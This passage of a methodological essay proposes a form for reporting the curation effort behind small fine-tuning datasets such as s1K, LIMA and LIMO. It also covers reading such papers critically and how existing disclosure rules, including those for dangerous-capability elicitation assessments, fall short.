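A team with a small reasoning dataset could compute EDL with almost no extra work from its training log and some held-out traces. For s1K, an average gap of a tenth of a bit per token would come to 470,000 bits, about 64 times the maximum information the selection could carry. The figure would be harder to interpret. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer where possible, because otherwise the measure mixes learning a format with learning an ability. In a reasoning trace, the way of working is part of what the student is supposed to learn, so the two can't be cleanly separated.

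### What an assessor needs

Someone deciding whether to release a model's weights wants to know who could bring out a dangerous ability and with what resources. The answer depends on what is already public. The s1 result, though harmless, shows how steeply the cost can fall:

| Already public | What remains to be done to match s1-32B |
|---|---|
| Base model and access to a teacher | Finding a recipe, with an unknown number of trial runs, then everything in the next row |
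| The recipe as well | At least 289,849 model calls and 7 H100-hours |
| The 1,000 examples as well | 7 H100-hours, or about $10 to $21 |
| The tuned model as well | Downloading and running it |

First-time cost is the right figure for an actor starting from scratch. Its breakdown matters more than its total, because different actors lack different resources. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes bounding what people could elicit as, in general, a comparison of labor and skills. If the assessor's team spent a month on elicitation and an outside group could spend a year, the team's failure is weak evidence about what that group could do. An assessor should therefore record the hours, expertise, computation and teacher models the team used, so that others can compare them with what a likely attacker has.

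The first-time cost is a barrier only until one capable group has done the curation and published the data, as happened with both s1 and LIMO. After that, the repeat cost is the right figure. For a release that nobody can undo, an assessor should estimate how likely such publication is, rather than assume that every attacker will have to repeat the search. For dangerous abilities, fewer groups may be willing to publish, and there may be no convenient pool of problems with known answers. Both would keep the cost high for longer than in mathematics.

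A full cost should list the teacher model as a separate entry, along with its score on the same test. An actor who repeats the s1 recipe needs a teacher that already scores about as well as the fine-tuned model will. The actor gains a model to run privately and modify, which can matter a great deal if the teacher's provider monitors its users or refuses some requests. But the experiment does not show what it would take to reach the same score without such a teacher. To find out, an assessor should make at least one attempt with no outside traces, for example by reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, and report its cost separately.

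A safety policy that limits elicitation effort should state the limit in hours, skills, computation and permitted teachers rather than in number of examples. A failed attempt within the limit shows only that this much effort was not enough, and a few hundred more bits of information might still elicit the ability.

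## Writing the report and checking someone else's

A curation account is useful to other people only if it is written so that they can compare it with other accounts. One page is enough. The nine-line form below can go in a paper's appendix or next to the dataset's download link.

| Line | What to enter |
|---|---|
| 1. Final set | Examples and tokens, the tokenizer, and the version of the dataset |
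| 2. Candidate pool | The size of each source, and the number of candidates left after each stage |
| 3. Model calls | Every model that generated, attempted, graded or labeled candidates, with its exact name, calls and tokens |
| 4. Human hours | Hours by task and skill, including time spent on rejected items |
| 5. Trial runs | The number of training runs besides the final one, with accelerator-hours and the chip |
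| 6. Final training | Accelerator-hours, chip, number of passes, and FLOPs if the model's size is public |
| 7. Control subset | The rule for choosing it, the number of draws and runs, and the scores of the untuned, control and curated models |
| 8. Inherited work | Earlier work that the project used but did not pay for, named specifically |
| 9. Unknown | Work that the team did but cannot put a number on |

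Authors should mark each figure as logged, calculated from other figures, or estimated. They should write "not recorded" rather than "0" for work they did but did not track.

The number of draws on line 7 is easy to overlook. Ivison and colleagues averaged their random baselines over three runs, each with newly drawn data, but reported single-run scores for the other selection methods. Readers need to know this to judge a gap of a point or two.

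### The form for s1K, LIMA and LIMO

The table shows the form filled in from the published papers. "Calc." marks figures calculated from reported numbers, and "est." marks those that also depend on an assumption. The LIMO column describes the July 2025 version.

| Line | s1K | LIMA | LIMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final set | 1,000 examples, 4.7 million tokens | 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens | 800 examples, tokens not reported |
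| Candidate pool | 59,029 → 54,116 → 51,581 → 24,496 → 1,000 | wikiHow: over 240,000 articles → 200; other pools not reported | "Tens of millions" → not reported → 2,125 → 800 |
| Model calls, generating | Gemini Flash Thinking: 59,029 calls, 212 million thinking tokens (calc.) | 0 | Three reasoning models: at least 12,750 solutions (est.), tokens not reported |
| Model calls, grading | Two Qwen models: at least 103,162 attempts (calc.); Claude 3.5 Sonnet: at least 127,658 marks and labels (calc.); tokens not reported | 0 | Up to 4 attempts per problem by a 7B model, then 32 by a 32B model; totals not reported |
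| Human hours | Not reported | Not reported; 70–300 (est.) | Not reported |
| Trial runs | Full pool: 394 H100-hours; three other sets of 1,000: hours not reported; total number not reported | Not reported | 19 runs, hours not reported |
| Final training | 7 H100-hours, 5 passes, 4.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs (calc.) | Hours not reported, 15 passes, 4.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs (calc.) | Hours not reported, 15 passes, 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs (est.) |
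| Control subset | AIME 2024: untuned 26.7%, random 36.7%, s1K 50.0% | Not reported for the 1,000 examples | Not reported |
| Inherited work | 14 existing question sets, Gemini, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Votes and moderation on three websites, Super-Natural Instructions, LLaMA 65B | Four named problem sets, the reasoning models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
| Unknown | Length of the Qwen attempts, number of trial runs | Reddit posts read to find 150 examples, number of trial runs | Problems that reached the second filter, origin of most of the pool |

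None of the three teams reported human hours. Apart from that, the s1 team left the fewest gaps, and its logs or invoices probably contained most of its missing figures.

For LIMO, Ye and colleagues ranked the 2,125 surviving problems by the quality of the best solution to each, and trained on the top 400, 800, 1,200, 1,600 and 2,000. The top 400 gave 57.5% on AIME 2024, the top 800 gave 63.3%, and the top 2,000 gave 69.6%. The final cut to the published count of 800 therefore made the dataset smaller and, if anything, the model slightly worse. The study has no random control, and training on a random 800 from the same 2,125 would show whether the ranking helped at all.

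### One sentence for the abstract

Few people read appendices, so the abstract needs a short version of the account. A template that fits most projects is:

*We fine-tuned on [number] examples chosen from [pool size] candidates, using [number] model calls, about [number] hours of [skill] work and [number] training runs; a random set of the same size scored [x], against [y] for ours.*

Muennighoff and colleagues describe their result as coming from "training on only 1,000 samples". They could have written:

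*We fine-tuned on 1,000 examples chosen from 59,029 candidates, all of which we had sent to Gemini for reasoning traces. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%; a random 1,000 from the same pool reached 36.7%.*

A title or slide has less room, and "1,000 examples chosen from 59,029 candidates, all with teacher traces" is close enough for most purposes. It slightly overstates the work because some requests to Gemini failed. Replacing "all with teacher traces" with "all sent to a teacher model" corrects this.

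For LIMO, an accurate short version would be "800 examples chosen from 2,125 problems that models had each attempted 36 times, after filtering a much larger pool". For each problem, the smaller model made four of those attempts, all of which failed, and the larger model made the other 32.

Results tables can give the same information compactly. In a column headed "# ex.", the entry for s1-32B could read "1K of 59K" instead of "1K". If a model's makers never published a pool size, its entry could read, for example, "17K of ?", which might encourage them to supply it.

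### If nobody kept records

Many teams will only think about this when they write the paper. They can still recover a good part of the account, usually in less than a day:

1. Count the lines in each intermediate data file. This gives the pool size and the survivors at each stage.
2. Download the usage record from each model provider. It normally lists tokens by model and by date.
3. Count the training jobs in the cluster's scheduler or in the folder of saved models, including the ones that crashed.
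4. Ask everyone who worked on the data for a low and a high estimate of their hours, separately, before anyone sees another person's answer. Calendars and the edit history of shared documents help.
5. List what is still missing.

The minimum worth publishing is the pool size, the names of the models that generated or graded candidates, how many people worked on the data and for how many weeks, and the number of training runs. "Four people, part-time, for about six weeks" is a poor measurement, but it shows that the work took far more than an afternoon.

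### What existing rules require

Teams already fill in several documents that overlap with the form. The oldest is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018, with a final version in 2021). A dataset's creators answer questions about whether it is a sample from a larger set, how they drew any such sample, who collected the data, how those people were compensated and over what period they worked. The answers cover the selection rule and some details of the labor, but not the hours worked, since a period of six months may contain 20 hours of work or 2,000.

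Authors submit a checklist with their papers to NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Under the 2025 version, they should give the computation used for each experiment and estimate the total. They should also disclose whether the whole project took more computation than the experiments in the paper, for instance because of preliminary or failed runs. This disclosure is the closest existing equivalent of line 5, but a plain "yes" would satisfy the wording.

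The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the most detailed rules for counting. But they require developers to count discarded, non-public synthetic data only when working out whether a model poses "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOPs of cumulative training computation. For other models, training compute means only the computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, so none of the computation used to generate or grade examples for a set like s1K would count.

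Even the cumulative rule leaves out much of what a curation account would include. It exempts failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score a model's outputs. The exemption for auxiliary models would probably also cover a scoring model trained to filter candidates. The guidelines do not mention grading passes by an existing model. Their general principle is to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, so grading that decides which examples to keep should count, but a developer could try to argue that it is diagnostic. Generating public synthetic data is also exempt, so whether the 212 million tokens count might depend on whether the company releases them.

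These rules are also designed for much larger amounts of compute. The smallest training run among the guidelines' worked examples took 7.5 × 10²² FLOPs, for a language model with 3.8 billion parameters. The European Commission accepts a 30% error, which is about 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs for that model. All the machine work on s1K that can be estimated, including the run on the full pool, comes to about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs at the high end, so the accepted error is about 75 times as large. That margin is reasonable for a law about very large models, but it means that complying with the law will not produce curation accounts.

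In 2025, Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting evaluations of dangerous capabilities, initially in chemistry and biology. It covers how developers elicited the model's performance, so a developer who fine-tuned a model for such an evaluation could attach the curation form to that part of the report.

None of the four documents has a line for the number of candidates left after each filter, the number of grading calls, the hours people spent on each curation task, or a control subset. Teams will have to add these to the form themselves, at least for now.

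### Checking a paper that gives only a count

A reader can often reconstruct more than the abstract suggests. The useful details tend to be in footnotes, appendices and the captions of tables.

1. **Find the pool and add up its sources.** The 16 sources of the s1 pool add up to exactly 59,029. Weighting each source's average trace length by its size gives 211 million tokens, within 1% of the total calculated from the overall average. The average lengths that Zhou and colleagues give for LIMA's sources likewise imply about 760,000 tokens, close to their rounded total. LIMO's named sources fall far short of the stated pool.

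2. **Follow the survivors from stage to stage, and compare the text with any pseudocode.** According to the main text of the s1 paper, the team took 384 questions from the 51,581 that passed the format checks, before the difficulty filter. In the appendix, the selection algorithm takes these questions from the 24,496 that passed the difficulty filter as well. If the appendix is right, the student model had failed every one of the 1,000 questions, not just the other 616. That would matter to anyone arguing about what the examples taught it.

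3. **List every point at which a model reads or writes something.** Multiply the number of items by the number of attempts, and treat the result as a minimum.

4. **Look for the people.** A footnote in the s1 paper credits three authors with collecting the questions and three with building the data pipeline. Two names appear in both groups, so at least four people worked on the data. Acknowledgments sometimes name others, though their work may not be curation. Ye and colleagues thank someone for labeling an internal benchmark, which belongs to testing.

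5. **Look for a development set.** Teams use one to compare versions of a model before the final test, so its existence suggests trial runs that the paper may not list. The s1 team kept recent AIME questions out of its pool because it used them during development.

6. **Check whether a "random" baseline is really a control.** It should have the same size, pool, teacher and training as the curated set. Ye and colleagues trained a comparison model on a random 100,000 problems from NuminaMath-CoT. That set is 125 times as large as LIMO, and its solutions come from elsewhere, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of selection.

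7. **Check what a ratio compares.** In their revised abstract, Ye and colleagues contrast LIMO's 63.3% on AIME 2024 with 6.5% for earlier fine-tuning that used a hundred times as much data. The 6.5% comes from the model trained on those 100,000 problems. The untuned model scored 16.5%, so the larger dataset had made it worse. "1% of the data" therefore means 1% of a dataset that did harm, at least with that training recipe.

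8. **Check the version.** Of the two LIMO datasets that Ye and colleagues offer for download, the one with 817 examples led to 57.1% on AIME 2024 and the one with 800 to 63.3%. Someone who combines the older count with the newer score describes a model that does not exist.

A paper may fail most of these checks and still have a sound result. If it leaves out both the pool and the control, a reader can accept that training on this set produced this score, but can't conclude either that the ability took little effort to bring out or that the curation took a lot of effort.

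### How accounts go wrong

It is easiest to count a stage twice when one piece of work serves two purposes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B attempted LIMO's problems 32 times each in the second filter, and it was also one of the three models that wrote candidate solutions. If the team reused correct attempts from the filter as candidate solutions, those tokens belong on the form once. The paper does not make clear whether it did. Double counting can also occur when projects share work. Ivison and colleagues trained a scoring model for the IFD selection method on a pool of 200,000 examples and used it again on 5.8 million. Separate accounts of the two selections could each include that training run, but anyone adding them together would have to subtract it once.

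The figure of 289,849 model calls for s1K is only a minimum, though it looks exact because it is a sum of exact numbers. If the Qwen models attempted the whole pool and Claude labeled everything that passed the format checks, the total is 346,726. "At least 290,000, and perhaps 350,000" better describes what anyone outside the team knows. Even the correct total would combine calls that generated several thousand tokens with calls that only named a subject, so it should always appear with the breakdown.

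A reader who finds only "$15" for a training run cannot tell whether it covers more hours at a low price or fewer at a high one. One line is enough to give the hours, the hourly price and the month when that price applied.

People sometimes remember too few hours, and a quick check is to compare their figure with the time it would take to read the material. If LIMO solutions average 8,000 tokens, each is roughly 6,000 words and takes 25 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Someone who remembers spending an afternoon studying solutions can have read about ten of them closely. If the same person also remembers comparing a hundred, one of the memories is wrong, unless they skimmed. Because they may have skimmed, the check is better used as a reason to ask a colleague about the figure than as a reason to correct it.

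Once authors start reporting curation effort, they may inflate it, because a large figure can look like evidence of care. They already have a reason to make the final count small and the pool large, since both make the selection seem more skillful. LIMA's wikiHow examples could truthfully be described as chosen from more than 240,000 articles, but a script sampled them by category and nobody read the other articles, so the size of the pool is almost no evidence of effort. Reporting how many candidates a model or a person actually examined at each stage would address this problem, and a control subset would also help.

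### Is the form too much work?

Researchers will not welcome another page, because they already complete long checklists that many of them regard as a formality. But most of the entries are numbers the team has to produce anyway to run the project, and only the log of human hours takes regular attention. At five minutes per person per working day, logging 300 hours of curation takes about three hours, or 1% of the curation time.

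The control subset requires more resources. For s1K, training on three random sets would take about 5% of the processor time the team spent on its single run with the full pool. A group that can barely afford one training run should be able to write "not run" on line 7 without losing its chance of publication, but it should then claim less in its abstract.

Large developers have a better objection, because one team may generate synthetic text that several later projects use in part or not at all, and by then nobody can say which computation belongs to which model. The developer can then report the work of generating the text once, as shared computation. This is hardly a problem for a dataset of a thousand examples with its own pipeline.

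The form may also put teams that report their effort honestly at a disadvantage. A team that reports 300 hours and 40 trial runs will look inefficient beside one that reports only "1,000 examples", even if the second team did more work. Early users of the form will face this disadvantage, and the form cannot remove it. Reviewers can reduce it by treating a missing entry as unknown rather than as zero, and by asking for the pool size whenever an abstract stresses a small count.

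### When the recipe is confidential

Most entries on the form are quantities. A company can report that it chose 1,000 examples from about 60,000 candidates, using about 200 hours of expert time, without revealing its prompts, filters or examples. It can also round figures to the nearest power of ten and describe a teacher model as "a stronger model of our own" instead of naming it.

Some entries reveal details that a developer may want to keep private. Readers can get some idea of how strict the filters were from the number of examples left after each stage, and the choice of teacher may be the most valuable part of the method. If the ability is dangerous, secrecy also serves the public, because a detailed account would make the work easier to repeat. A developer in that position can publish the totals and give the full form to an outside assessor or a regulator under a confidentiality agreement.

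A company is usually still entitled to publish none of this, but then it should not advertise the example count as a sign of how little work was needed. If it keeps the pool, the model calls and the hours secret, it can accurately say that the final set had 1,000 examples and that the effort behind it is undisclosed.
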